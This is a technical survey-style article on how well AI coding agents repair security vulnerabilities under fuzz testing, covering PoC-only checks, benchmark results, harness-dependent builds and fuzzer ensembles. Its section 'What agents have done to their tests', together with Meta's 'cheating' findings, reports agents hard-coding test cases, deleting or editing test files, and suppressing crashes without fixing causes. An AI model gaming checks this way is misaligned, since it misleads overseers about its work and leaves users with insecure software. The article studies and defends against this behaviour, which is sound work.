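Regehr's agent had to satisfy a fuzzer that generated thousands of new programs after each repair. Systems that patch vulnerabilities often only have to stop a single proof-of-concept input (PoC) from crashing the program, which is a much weaker test. This is the extreme case of developing against one fuzzer, because the input distribution contains only one input. Even a patch that recognised the PoC by its exact bytes and rejected it would pass.

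Researchers have often counted a fault as repaired when the input that OSS-Fuzz found no longer crashes the program. By this measure, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz* that their agent could repair 52.4% of 588 faults. Some agents check their own patches with little more than the crashing input. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes one that compiles the project after each edit, replays that input and runs the existing tests, then stops the first time a patch passes all three checks.

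Patches from the best agents now pass the PoC check almost every time. But researchers who test more inputs and check the program's output find that many of these patches are incomplete or change what the program does.

### A fault in mruby that the patch left in place

*PatchBench* illustrates the problem using a fault in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language. mruby compiles a program into simple instructions called bytecode, then runs them on a virtual machine. The compiler and the virtual machine must use the same convention for passing arguments to a function. The compiler puts each argument in its own storage slot if a call has 14 or fewer, and packs them all into an array in a single slot if it has 15 or more. The virtual machine checks only the number of arguments, and if there are 15 it treats them as packed in an array.

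The compiler got this wrong for some assignments in which a keyword argument and the assigned value take up two extra slots, so 13 ordinary arguments make 15 in total. The compiler should have started packing at 13 ordinary arguments, but one condition used 14. It left the 15 arguments unpacked, and the virtual machine treated an ordinary value as the address of an array. The sanitizer reported an invalid memory read in the virtual machine, and nothing in its report pointed to the compiler.

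mruby's developers corrected the condition in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check in the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, that tests whether the value really is an array. This stopped the PoC from crashing the program, but the compiler still produced the wrong bytecode, with two consequences:

- The crash occurred in the method that assigns to part of a string. Other routines read their arguments in the same way, and the agent did not change them. A similar assignment to part of an array still causes an invalid read.
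- If the first argument happens to be an array, it passes the new check. The virtual machine then unpacks it as if it were the whole argument list, and the program carries on with the wrong arguments and gives a wrong answer.

A fuzzer could expose the invalid read by trying assignments to arrays. It could also generate the input that gives a wrong answer, but it would record that run as a success if its oracle only detects crashes and memory errors.

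### Input shortfall and oracle shortfall

The mruby patch shows two separate weaknesses in the PoC check. A patched program can still crash on inputs the check did not try, and it can misbehave in ways the oracle cannot detect, such as by giving a wrong answer. Only the first weakness is overfitting to inputs, because the second would remain even if a fuzzer tried every possible input.

A fuzzer can run an input that a patch handles wrongly and still miss the fault if its oracle detects only crashes. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a crash in PHP's range() function, which produces a list of values between two limits. The call range(9.9, []) crashed because the code mistook an empty array for a string. One possible patch checks that both limits are strings before the code reads them as strings, and raises an error if either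 is not. This stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests. But the patch also rejects range(9.9, '0'), a valid call in which PHP should convert the text '0' to a number. A fuzzer that tried this call would trigger an error message but no crash.

A faulty patch can do more harm than rejecting a call. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) describes a vulnerability that let attackers bypass a login by corrupting a cache of earlier login checks. A language model patched it by removing the password from the key used to look up cached results. This stopped the known attack but disrupted normal logins.

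Each shortfall needs its own remedy. More varied crashing inputs reduce the input shortfall, whether they come from another fuzzer or, as in the AI Cyber Challenge, from other teams. They don't reduce the oracle shortfall and could make it worse, because an agent can stop many crashing inputs by rejecting more input of every kind. Regehr's advice to combine checks that push in opposite directions applies here too.

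### AutoPatchBench and more fuzzing with the same harness

Running the fuzzer again on the patched program is a better check than replaying the PoC. Meta tested this in April 2025 with AutoPatchBench, a benchmark of 136 C and C++ faults that OSS-Fuzz found. The published results cover an easier subset of 113 faults, each with its cause in a single function.

The patch generator gave a language model the crash trace (the list of functions active when the program crashed) and the source code of those functions, and asked it to rewrite one of them. If the new version did not compile or still crashed on the PoC, the generator sent the model the error message and had it try again. With every model tested, the generator produced a patch that passed both checks for about 60% of the faults.

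Meta then fuzzed each patched program for ten minutes using the harness that had found the original crash. It used differential testing to compare the patches that survived with the developers' own repair. It ran both versions on inputs obtained from fuzzing, paused them after the repaired code had run, and compared arguments, return values and local variables. Between 5% and 11% of the faults had a patch that passed every check.

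For one model, Llama 4 Maverick, security experts also reviewed the 44 patches that had survived fuzzing:

| Stage | Patches remaining |
|---|---|
| Compiled and stopped the original crash | 73 |
| Survived ten minutes of fuzzing | 44 |
| Passed differential testing | 12 |
| Accepted by experts | 5 |

Fuzzing was worth doing because it eliminated 29 patches that the PoC check had accepted. But only 5 of the 44 surviving patches (11%) were acceptable, compared with 5 of the original 73 (7%), assuming that none of the 29 eliminated patches was acceptable.

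Ten minutes is short compared with the 23-hour runs on FuzzBench, so running the same fuzzer for longer might have caught some of the other 39 wrong patches. However, differential testing rejected 32 of the 39 using inputs that came from fuzzing. On those inputs, the patched program behaved differently from the correct one but did not crash, which suggests that the oracle was the bigger problem. Meta does not report how many of the 39 could still crash on some other input, so the effects of the short run and the oracle cannot be separated exactly.

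Differential testing also accepted seven patches that the experts rejected, so the 5% to 11% figures probably overstate how many faults the models fixed. For Llama 4 Maverick, 12 of 113 faults had a patch that passed every automatic check, but the experts accepted a patch for only 5, or about 4%.

These low rates are weak evidence about current agents, because the models are old and the generator required them to assume that the cause lay in the crash trace, which Meta found was often untrue. Meta also observed "cheating", in which a model changed or removed code to prevent the crash without fixing the cause. This happened more often when the generator had the model retry in the same conversation. Repeated feedback from a weak check may therefore encourage superficial repairs, though Meta gives no figures for this.

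### PatchBench and fuzzing around the crash

*PatchBench*, published in September 2026, tests newer agents on 213 faults from 32 C and C++ projects. Each agent receives the PoC and the sanitizer's report, and can read and edit the whole project. The evaluation then tests the agent's patch on inputs from two kinds of fuzzer, each run for ten minutes per fault.

An undirected fuzzer tries to reach as much of the program as possible. *PatchBench* uses the one OSS-Fuzz uses for that harness, such as libFuzzer, and starts it from at most ten inputs derived from the PoC. A directed fuzzer concentrates on one part of the program. The one used here, ConcFuzz, alters the PoC to make inputs that follow its path up to a certain branch and then diverge. Many of these inputs trigger the same fault in a slightly different way. Others run much of the same code without crashing, so they help check that a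 patch has not damaged normal behaviour.

The directed fuzzer found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per fault, against 4 for the undirected fuzzer. An undirected fuzzer spends most of its effort on code unrelated to the fault, which may help explain why so many bad patches survived Meta's ten minutes of fuzzing. *PatchBench* still runs both kinds, because inputs that stay close to one path can miss problems elsewhere. It does not report how many bad patches each kind caught, so it is unclear whether directed fuzzing also rejects more of them.

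Both fuzzers run on the unpatched program, so every agent's patch for a given fault is tested on the same inputs. *PatchBench* keeps a crashing input only if a carefully reviewed reference patch stops the crash. A correct patch therefore can't fail because of an unrelated fault in the same program.

The final stage tests normal behaviour. The patched program must not cause memory errors on harmless inputs, and it must produce the same output as the program with the reference patch. It must also pass every unit test that the reference version passes. The table shows the share of the 213 faults for which an agent's patch passed each stage:

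| Agent | Original PoC | All crashing inputs | Normal behaviour as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

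Checking a patch only against the proof-of-concept (PoC) input inflates the average success rate by a factor of 1.83. It can also rank agents in the wrong order. When both models ran in the open-source framework OpenHands, GPT-5 stopped the PoC crash far more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash, but Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly repaired slightly more faults.

On average, testing patches on additional crashing inputs lowers their success rate by 17 percentage points, and checking normal behaviour lowers it by another 21. The split is approximate, because a patch that fails both kinds of test counts only towards the 17 points. Most of the 21 points come from wrong outputs and failed unit tests, which a crash-only fuzzer would miss. A few of the failures on normal behaviour are new memory errors, but 95.7% of patches caused none on harmless inputs.

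The 17 points also don't measure how badly the patches overfitted. A patch fails the security check if even one crashing input still causes a memory error, so a patch that generalizes well and stops 32 of 33 variants counts the same as one that stops the PoC but none of the variants. *PatchBench* does not report the share of crashing inputs that each patch stops, which a tester would need to distinguish the two.

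Its manual review found that Codex had added a local check near the crash, as in mruby, in 41 of its 81 patches that stopped the PoC but failed a later check. In the chemistry library RDKit, for example, Codex enlarged one array just before the program wrote past its end, but other inputs carried the same bad values into different arrays.

Other patches prevented the crash but changed the program's results. Assimp, a library that reads 3D models, overflowed a buffer because a loop skipped some faces of a model without updating its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which stopped the overflow but changed the number of faces in the output. Buttercup, an agent built for the AI Cyber Challenge, stopped an overflow in the network-analysis library nDPI by deleting the whole block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections.

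Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per fault increased Codex's success rate only slightly, from 59.2% to 61.5%. For 67 of the 213 faults, no agent produced a correct repair within the original limits.

### How the choice of faults affects the results

*PatchBench* selects difficult faults. It includes a fault only if the developers' fix lies outside the functions in the crash trace, so an agent that adds a check at the point of the crash is probably working in the wrong place. The benchmark is therefore good at detecting superficial repairs but a poor guide to how common they are.

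In SEC-bench, an older benchmark, developers fixed 92 of the 300 faults outside the crash trace. *PatchBench* reports that 81% of the patches Codex wrote for SEC-bench changed a function in the trace. For the 92 faults that developers fixed elsewhere, the figure was 64%. Patching at the point of the crash is often reasonable, but Codex also did it in many cases where the cause was somewhere else.

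Le, Shi and Xing collected 112 faults from 84 C, C++, Go and Rust projects without selecting them in this way. They checked each patch by replaying the PoC and by running the tests that developers had added when they fixed the fault. Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the PoC for 90.2% of the faults but passed the developers' tests for only 60.7%. About a third of the patches that a PoC check would have accepted therefore failed the developers' tests. For Claude Code with Opus 4.8 on *PatchBench*, the equivalent figure is 42%. So the problem isn't limited to faults with a distant cause, although it is probably less severe for ordinary faults.

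A failure on the developers' tests can reflect either shortfall, because these tests add new inputs and specify the correct outputs. They can also reject a patch that is secure but departs from the project's conventions, so not every failure means the fault remains. Existing test suites caught much less. Patches from each of the three models that Le, Shi and Xing compared passed them for at least 94% of the faults.

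Newer models did better on both measures. From Claude Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, the pass rate on the PoC rose from 77.7% to 90.2%, and on the developers' tests from 43.8% to 60.7%. Models may have seen the real fixes for public faults during training, which may explain part of the result. *PatchBench* found that between 22% and 28% of agents' patches for SEC-bench closely resembled the developers' own. It reduced that share to below 2% in its own tasks by moving old faults into newer versions of each project and rewriting the surrounding code. Le, Shi and Xing used historical faults without such changes, so their figures may overstate how well the same models would repair a new fault.

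### What changes when the agent sees the crashing input

Le, Shi and Xing tested what difference it makes to give an agent the input that will be used to judge its patch. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.0 on the 62 Go faults in their collection, once with only a description of each fault and once with the proof of concept (PoC) as well, written as a short, readable Go program.

When the agent could see the PoC, its patches stopped the crash for 59 faults instead of 43, and passed the developers' hidden tests for 30 instead of 26. This is not overfitting in the strict sense, because the hidden score rose too. But most of the apparent improvement didn't carry over to the hidden tests, and with one run per condition, the increase of four could be chance.

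For the 25 C and C++ faults, the PoC was usually a binary file. Whether or not the agent was given the PoC, 23 patches stopped the crash and 9 passed the developers' tests. The agent already had a crash trace showing where the program failed, and the raw bytes probably added little useful information.

*P2Patch* tested for incomplete repairs more directly by having a second agent attack each patch. It used 101 vulnerabilities from C, C++ and Java projects, and both agents used Claude Haiku 4.5. In 41 runs (41%), the attacking agent found another way to trigger the same vulnerability after the patch had stopped the original exploit. That figure is an upper limit, because *P2Patch* did not check automatically whether each new exploit was different or only an old one re-encoded. Unlike a fixed set of inputs, the attacks adapt to the patch, so they can expose weaknesses that earlier fuzzing would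 not have reached.

Each successful attack became another input that the next patch had to stop. The attacking agent kept finding new attacks in later rounds. It succeeded in 37% of the runs that reached a second round, 53% of those that reached a third and 50% of those that reached a fourth, though only eight runs got that far.

*P2Patch* then scored the final patches on exploits that people had written separately and the agents never saw. Patches written from a description alone stopped an average of 78.1% of the exploits that the official repairs stopped. Requiring the patch to stop one working exploit added 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Adding the more varied exploits from later attacks contributed another 3.8 points, a statistically significant gain, but the average still reached only 84.7%. The whole process cost $2.09 per vulnerability instead of $0.45.

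An acceptance test that checks only whether a patch stops the PoC would be especially harmful as a training reward. On *PatchBench*'s tasks, about 45% of the patches that stopped the PoC failed another check, so nearly half of the rewarded examples would teach the model to write bad repairs. Le, Shi and Xing warn about using benchmark results this way. Meta suggests that its own tools could supply a reward. That reward would be safer if it included differential testing, but in Meta's case study even differential testing accepted more wrong patches than right ones.

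### Human patches and the need for a reference

People also write patches that fit only the reported attack. *P2Patch* describes a vulnerability in plexus-utils, a Java library that extracts archives. An archive could contain a file named "../escape.txt", which the library would write outside the intended folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's full path began with the path of that folder. This stopped the reported attack, but if the folder was /tmp/x/target, a file in /tmp/x/target_EVIL also passed, because its path begins with the same text. The developers closed this gap in 2025 by requiring a slash after the folder's name.

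*SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) cites an estimate that about 7% of security patches don't fully fix the vulnerability and another 5% introduce a new one. Failure rates for AI-written patches look much higher, but the comparison is unreliable because the studies used different faults and checks. A fair comparison would test human and AI patches for the same faults on the same inputs.

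Outside a benchmark, a tester also has no correct patch to compare with, but can compare the patched program with the original on harmless inputs. *Web Application Vulnerability Repair via Context-Aware Fault Localization and Directed Differential Fuzzing* (Wang and Meng) does this for PHP web applications. The system runs the vulnerable and patched versions side by side and sends variations on the original attack to both. It rejects a patch if an attack still works, if PHP reports a new error, or if harmless requests receive different responses. Without this fuzzing, 35.7% of the defective patches would have gone undetected.

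Comparing a patched program with the original is an imperfect test, because a correct repair sometimes has to change the program's behaviour. In mruby, the developers' patch made some valid programs work for the first time, which the comparison would count as a difference. The tester then has to decide which version is right.

Even with a good reference, the test inputs can miss an incomplete fix. *PatchBench* reports a manual review of patches that had passed its whole evaluation. About 7% of those from Codex, and a similar share from Atlantis, a system built for the AI Cyber Challenge, left the fault partly unfixed. None of the directed, undirected or unit-test inputs exercised the behavior that these patches had changed.

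## Can code behave differently when it is being fuzzed?

A fuzzer usually tests a modified version of a program, under conditions that the program's users never create. The compiler adds coverage recording and often a sanitizer, and the harness calls one part of the program many thousands of times in a single process. LLVM warns that one input can silently corrupt memory and a later input can then cause a crash. A shipped program that reads one file and exits might never crash this way.

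Developers often also change the program itself for fuzzing, usually for good reasons. The fuzzer then tests the modified version, so an agent that repairs the code until the fuzzer finds no more faults may still leave faults in the version that users run.

### Why developers make special builds for fuzzing

LLVM's libFuzzer manual describes two kinds of code that interfere with fuzzing, one of which is code that uses random numbers. If a program seeds its random number generator from the clock, the same input can take different paths on different runs. The fuzzer then saves many nearly identical inputs because each one appears to reach new code.

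The other kind is code that verifies checksums. A PNG image stores a checksum with each block of data, and the library that reads PNG files checks it against the data. Nearly every image with randomly changed data would fail this check, so the fuzzer would hardly test the code that runs after it.

LLVM's solution is a compile-time switch named FUZZING_BUILD_MODE_UNSAFE_FOR_PRODUCTION. In the manual's example, the random number generator starts from zero when the switch is on and from the current time when it is off. The idea came from the developers of BoringSSL, Google's cryptography library, according to BoringSSL's *Simplfy fuzzer build*.

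Projects differ in how much they change their code's behaviour for fuzzing. According to BoringSSL's *Fuzz testing*, the library's full fuzzer mode sends data unencrypted and ignores the results of signature checks on secure connections, among other changes. These changes would probably have made other programs using the library malfunction, so the developers split the mode in two. The standard switch now only makes random numbers predictable, and a harness has to turn on the rest separately.

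OpenSSL, the library from which BoringSSL descends, also makes random numbers predictable but leaves its hash checks on. Its stored inputs contain the correct hashes for those numbers. Bitcoin Core, the main software that runs the Bitcoin network, relaxes its proof-of-work check, which normally shows that someone did a great deal of computation to produce a block of transactions. The fuzzing version accepts any block whose hash has a zero in one particular bit, as half of all hashes do.

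Every such change leaves some of the shipped code untested. If an agent writes a faulty checksum comparison and the fuzzing build skips it, running the fuzzer longer will not expose the fault.

The fuzzing build can also crash on inputs that the shipped program would have rejected. Whether such a crash matters depends on which check the fuzzing build skipped. A crash found by skipping a checksum is a real vulnerability, because anyone can calculate a correct checksum for a malicious image. A crash found by skipping a signature check may be harmless if an attacker would have to forge the signature to trigger it.

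### Harness dependence

A program is harness-dependent on an input if the build that the fuzzer tests, run inside the harness, behaves differently on that input from the shipped build run outside it. Behaviour means the output and any failure, but not the speed, since recording coverage slows down every program. For an input distribution D, the rate of harness dependence is the probability that the program is harness-dependent on an input drawn from D.

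If the shipped program fails on an input, either the program also fails inside the harness or the input is one on which it is harness-dependent. It follows that, for inputs drawn from D:

failure rate of the shipped program ≤ failure rate inside the harness + rate of harness dependence

One record parser rejects long records only in its fuzzing build. It never fails inside the harness, but its rate of harness dependence is 50% on records from the held-out fuzzer.

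A badly written harness is enough to cause harness dependence, even if nobody intends it. *FuzzAgent* (2026) reports that at least 94% of the crashes from each of three earlier automated systems for fuzzing libraries were false positives. Its own system has an agent investigate each crash, which reduced the rate to 20.31%. Many false positives arise because the harness calls the library in a way that the library's documentation forbids, so a program that used the library properly would not crash.

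A coding agent given these crashes as findings might add unnecessary checks to sound code, or it might correct the harness, which would be the right response. An edit to a harness is therefore not in itself evidence of cheating.

### Software doping

Researchers outside fuzzing have tried to define software that behaves well only under test. *Is your software on dope?* (D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues, 2017) starts from the Volkswagen scandal, in which engine software limited emissions properly only in or near the conditions of the official laboratory test. The paper calls such software doped and other software clean.

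Their first definition compares copies of a program that run with different settings. The program is clean if, for each standard input, its output is the same under all the agreed settings. For example, a printer is doped if it prints a document with its manufacturer's own cartridge but refuses to print it with a compatible one. In fuzzing, the two settings can be inside and outside the harness, so a program is clean if it is not harness-dependent on any standard input.

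This definition covers only standard inputs, so the Volkswagen software passes if the standard inputs are the laboratory conditions. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore add a second definition, under which a program is robustly clean if small departures from a standard input cause only small changes in the output. Formally, an input within a distance κ_in of a standard input must produce an output within a distance κ_out of the standard input's output.

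They illustrate this with a simplified engine whose throttle goes from 0 to 2, but which the laboratory tests only up to 1. An honest engine emits half the throttle value, so it emits 0.5 at a throttle of 1 and 1 at a throttle of 2. The cheating engine also emits 0.5 at a throttle of 1, but outside the tested range it uses less exhaust-cleaning fluid, so it emits 2 at a throttle of 2. If κ_in is 2 and κ_out is 1, the honest engine's change of 0.5 is acceptable, but the cheating engine's change of 1.5 is not.

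Someone has to choose the standard inputs, distances and tolerances beforehand, and these choices can change whether code passes. For the record parser, suppose the standard inputs are the valid records that the development fuzzer can produce, which have at most 4,094 bytes of data. Distance is the difference in length, and the parser must handle every valid record within the tolerance without crashing. The repair that copies records into a 4,096-byte buffer then fails the definition at a tolerance of 2 bytes, while the original 16-bit counter passes until the tolerance reaches 28,674 bytes. A small tolerance can therefore detect code that closely fits the fuzzer's limits, but it misses faults further away.

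Under the first definition, the parser with the fuzzing flag is clean if the standard inputs are only the fuzzer's short records, and doped if they are all valid records. A tester should therefore take the standard inputs from the format's specification instead of from the fuzzer. But BoringSSL's fuzzer mode would also count as doped if the standard inputs included a connection with a bad signature, even though its developers openly document the difference. A tester can use the definition to establish that behaviour differs, but someone still has to decide whether the difference is acceptable.

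D'Argenio and colleagues left intent out of their formal definitions because it is very hard to establish. They mention an iPhone update that disabled phones after unauthorised repairs, which looked deliberate but turned out to be a glitch. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) also leaves out intent and calls software doped whenever it fails the chosen definition of cleanness.

### What agents have done to their tests

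Coding agents sometimes interfere with their tests. Regehr has seen them leave out inconvenient benchmarks and rig the harness that measures code coverage. He adds that people discover some of this only if they watch the agent work and inspect the result. These are one researcher's observations, and he does not say how often it happened.

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three coding agents programming problems in a folder that also contained the test cases and testing script, which the agents could edit. On 145 well-specified problems, Codex with GPT-5 hard-coded test cases once and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 did so three times. Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro changed a test file once before testing. It also deleted test files five times after its solution had passed. Gabor and colleagues think it probably learned to do this from being trained to tidy up.

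Hard-coding was much more common on nine other problems, where the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions. Codex did it on four of them, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems are too few to give a reliable rate, and all three models date from 2025. Still, agents might do the same when a fuzzing harness reports false crashes, since correct code cannot pass that harness either.

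None of these accounts describes agent-written code that detects a fuzzer and changes its behaviour. The nearest case is GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut in *KernelBench-Verified*, which applied only to the benchmark's known test configuration. The shortcut is evidence that a model can write code that depends on being tested, but not that models do so against fuzzers, whose inputs vary far more.

### Keeping the harness and build files out of reach

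One defence is to keep the harness, the build files and the oracle's settings where the agent can't change them, and to build the program from clean copies of these files. Gabor and colleagues detected edits to the test files but didn't block them. Write protection would have prevented the six cases in which Gemini CLI changed or deleted these files.

Protection would not have prevented any of the hard-coding, because the agents put it in their own solutions. For the same reason, protecting the build file does not stop the program's source code from depending on the fuzzing switch. Protection also keeps the agent from fixing mistakes in the harness, so the agent should be able to report a suspected mistake and propose a correction for a person to accept or reject.

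### Replaying the fuzzer's inputs through the shipped program

A more direct defence is to save a sample of the fuzzer's inputs, run each one both inside the harness and through the shipped program, and investigate any difference in the results. Much of this needs no new tools. When given a list of files, libFuzzer runs the harness on each one unaltered. OpenSSL provides test programs that can replay a crash without a fuzzing build.

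The replayed sample should be large. Suppose 10 million independent inputs cause no failures inside the harness, and the tester replays 3,000 of them, chosen at random, outside it and finds no differences. By the rule of three, the program could still behave differently outside the harness on about 0.1% of inputs. The shipped program's failure rate could be about as high, and running more inputs inside the harness would not rule that out.

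Replay works less well when the fuzzing build skips a check. The fuzzing build accepts an altered PNG with the wrong checksum, but the shipped library rejects it, so the two results differ and the replay does not test the code after the check. The tester can usually correct the checksum before the replay, but a valid signature is harder to produce because it requires the private key.

Random numbers cause a similar problem. OpenSSL's stored inputs for secure connections depend on the predictable numbers, so replaying them may require the fuzzing switch after all. Bitcoin Core's developers have discussed the same difficulty. *fuzz* (ajtowns, 2025) proposed letting them replay fuzzing inputs in an ordinary debug build, optionally with the real proof-of-work check and random numbers. A reviewer worried that some crashes could then not be reproduced, though he had not yet seen this happen.

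Even that replay does not test the program that users run. Bitcoin Core's fuzzing harness will not run in a release build, because some internal checks there no longer stop the program when they fail. A shipped program also has no sanitizer, so it may read past the end of a buffer and still produce the right output, an error that comparing outputs would miss. A third build, with the sanitizer on and the fuzzing switch off, would catch many such errors.

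Saved inputs from a coverage-guided fuzzer's pool are also a biased sample, because the fuzzer selected them using coverage of the fuzzing build. They may hardly exercise code that exists only in the shipped version. To address this, BoringSSL runs separate fuzzers for its client and server code with fuzzer mode off. These fuzzers test the cryptographic checks, though they have more trouble getting past them.

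### Reviewing code that depends on the build

A reviewer can also read every piece of code that depends on the fuzzing switch. The switch's standard name makes most of it easy to find, and reading it all is manageable if there are few pieces. During the discussion of ajtowns's proposal, another reviewer counted only one piece of such code in Bitcoin Core outside the test code, in the proof-of-work check, and argued for keeping the number as low as possible. marcofleon (2024), in *fuzz*, had proposed using the switch there so that the simplified check could never reach a release.

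A sensible rule for agent-written code is to require a person to approve any new code that depends on the switch. The reviewer should ask which check or source of randomness the change disables, and which other test covers the code that the fuzzer will now skip. The reviewer should almost always reject a fix that takes effect only in the fuzzing build, because it stops the crash during fuzzing but leaves the bug in the shipped program.

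Such a review can miss differences caused by something other than the switch, such as compiler settings or memory left over from earlier inputs. It also can't find faults that are the same in every build, such as the parser's 16-bit counter.

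## Do several different fuzzers prevent overfitting?

The record parser's 16-bit counter fails in every build, so only a different kind of input can expose it, and a second fuzzer may supply one. Requiring an agent to satisfy several fuzzers should reduce overfitting, because its code can then fail unnoticed only where all of them are weak. However, there seems to be no published experiment in which agents wrote the same program against one fuzzer and against several. Most of the evidence comes from studies that counted bugs in programs nobody was repairing.

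### How fuzzers work together

A fuzzer ensemble runs several fuzzers on one program at the same time and passes useful inputs between them. *BandFuzz* (2025) gives the usual reason for combining them, which is that each fuzzer's design relies on assumptions that suit only some programs.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2018) explain in *EnFuzz* why it matters that fuzzers exchange inputs, using the example of a function that takes two strings and crashes only if one is "Magic Str" and the other is "Magic Num". Suppose one fuzzer can find only the first string and another can find only the second. If they run separately, neither causes the crash. But once the first fuzzer passes on an input that contains "Magic Str", the second only has to add "Magic Num" to cause it.

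In EnFuzz, each fuzzer copies an input to a common pool if the input reaches new code or causes a new crash. Every 120 seconds, a monitor runs the new inputs and sends out those that increase the fuzzers' combined coverage.

Chen and colleagues tested several combinations on 24 real programs, with four processor cores and 24 hours for each. Four copies of libFuzzer, the best single fuzzer, found 37 bugs, and four copies of AFL found 34. The mixed sets did as follows:

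| Fuzzers | Exchange of inputs | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| AFL (two copies), AFLFast, FairFuzz | No | 12 |
| AFL (two copies), AFLFast, FairFuzz | Yes | 37 |
| AFL, AFLFast, FairFuzz, QSYM | Yes | 41 |
| AFL, AFLFast, FairFuzz, libFuzzer | Yes | 53 |
| AFL, AFLFast, libFuzzer, Radamsa | Yes | 60 |

AFLFast and FairFuzz are modified versions of AFL, and a mix of the three found only three more bugs than four copies of AFL. Replacing one copy of AFL with libFuzzer, which records coverage differently, exposed 16 more. On OpenThread, a networking program, libFuzzer alone found four bugs and the other three together found none. The best set also included Radamsa, which distorts sample files without using coverage. Every set ran four fuzzers, so the gain came from variety. The counts are approximate because Chen and colleagues treated crashes at the same place in the code as the same bug.

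Chen and colleagues chose their sets of fuzzers by hand. In *Cupid*, Güler, Görz and colleagues (2020) instead ran each fuzzer alone on a training set and used the results to predict which combinations would cover the most code. The correlation between predicted and measured results was about 0.81 in one experiment and 0.61 in another, according to the project's *cupid artifact eval* page.

A fixed combination can also become a poor choice during a run. In an example from *autofz* (Fu, Lee and Kim, 2023), the fuzzer Angora led at first on exiv2, a tool that reads image metadata, but two others overtook it after about two hours. Their system therefore repeatedly gives every fuzzer the same inputs and the same short amount of time, then gives most of the processor time to those that made the most progress. They report that autofz found 152% more bugs on average than individual fuzzers did.

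*CAROL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent comparison, found much smaller gains. It reimplemented autofz and two other scheduling methods, gave each the same six fuzzers, and ran them on the nine programs of the Magma benchmark. The three methods found 28.4 to 29.0 bugs on average, and the best single fuzzer found 28.4. So these ensembles saved the user from guessing which fuzzer was best, but they found hardly any more bugs than that fuzzer did.

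CAROL itself found 34.2. It uses 15 signals, such as how long a fuzzer has gone without progress, to predict how much each fuzzer would achieve next. Liu and colleagues were promoting their own method, so the results for their versions of the older systems deserve a little caution. But they kept the fuzzers, seeds and harness the same for every method, which earlier comparisons often did not.

Schedulers like these can leave an agent working against what is in effect one fuzzer. On libtiff, an image library, CAROL gave one fuzzer more than 90% of the processor time throughout the run. That may be the quickest way to find bugs in a finished program, but it is a drawback while an agent is still repairing the code. Guaranteeing every fuzzer a minimum share of the time would avoid this, but finding bugs would take somewhat longer.

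The best-known recent ensemble is Atlantis, Team Atlanta's entry in the AI Cyber Challenge. The team added any technique that found something the others did not. Its Java system, described in *ATLANTIS* (2025), merges the inputs from all its fuzzers, removes those that add no coverage, and sends the rest back to every fuzzer. The system also adds inputs from language models and from concolic execution, which solves for an input that makes the program take a given branch.

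Atlantis's win in the 2025 final is weak evidence for ensembles. It scored 392.8 points, against 219.4 for the runner-up, but Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, attribute the margin mainly to reliability, because Atlantis's two closest rivals stopped working partway through.

### An ensemble as one broader fuzzer

Mathematically, several fuzzers that don't exchange inputs are equivalent to one fuzzer whose input distribution is a mixture of theirs. If K fuzzers each produce an equal share of the inputs, the mixture produces any given input at least 1/K as often as the fuzzer that produces it most often.

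Using several fuzzers affects both terms of the transfer bound. The share of real inputs that fuzzing can never produce now includes only inputs that none of the fuzzers can produce. Adding a fuzzer that often produces a neglected kind of input can also greatly reduce M, the largest factor by which an input is more common in real use than in fuzzing. Dividing the time among K fuzzers increases M by at most a factor of K.

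For the record parser, suppose half the inputs come from the development fuzzer, which produces only short records, and half from a fuzzer that draws lengths evenly from 0 to 65,535. The 16-bit counter never fails on the short records and fails on half of the others, so it fails on 25% of all inputs. The agent would probably receive a failing input within seconds. Adding a third fuzzer with a 4,096-byte limit would lower the rate only to about 17%.

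Code can still overfit to an ensemble of fuzzers. An agent could fix every failure the ensemble finds and leave those it misses, such as a failure that occurs only when a file contains two long records. An ensemble therefore helps less when its fuzzers tend to miss the same failures.

### Shared blind spots

The optimistic argument for using several fuzzers assumes that their misses are independent. If each of three fuzzers misses 30% of the faults in a program, the chance that all three miss a given fault is then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

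Now suppose the three fuzzers use the same harness, and 20% of the faults are in code that the harness never reaches. Each fuzzer still misses 30% in total, so it misses 10 percentage points' worth of the 80% that it can reach, or one fault in eight. If those misses are independent, all three miss (1/8)³ of the reachable faults, which is about 0.2% of them. The ensemble as a whole misses:

20% + 80% × (1/8)³ ≈ 20.2%

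That is over seven times the optimistic figure. Two fuzzers would miss 21.25%, so adding the third reduces the misses by only about one percentage point. Ten fuzzers would still miss 20%. A second harness that reached half of the missing code could reduce the misses much more than any number of extra fuzzers.

These percentages are invented, but in real ensembles, all the fuzzers do miss many of the same bugs. CAROL's six fuzzers shared a harness and seeds, and four of them descended from AFL. Even with the best scheduling, they triggered only 49.6% of the bugs that Liu and colleagues counted as reachable. In PHP, all five scheduling methods found the same three bugs, although the harness reached the locations of other bugs. Longer runs might have found some of the missed bugs.

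Seeds can have a similar effect. Sharing inputs clearly helps find bugs, since EnFuzz's results were very poor without it. But it also makes the fuzzers more alike, because they all start altering the same examples. A sensible compromise is to let most of the fuzzers share inputs and keep at least one separate, starting from its own seeds.

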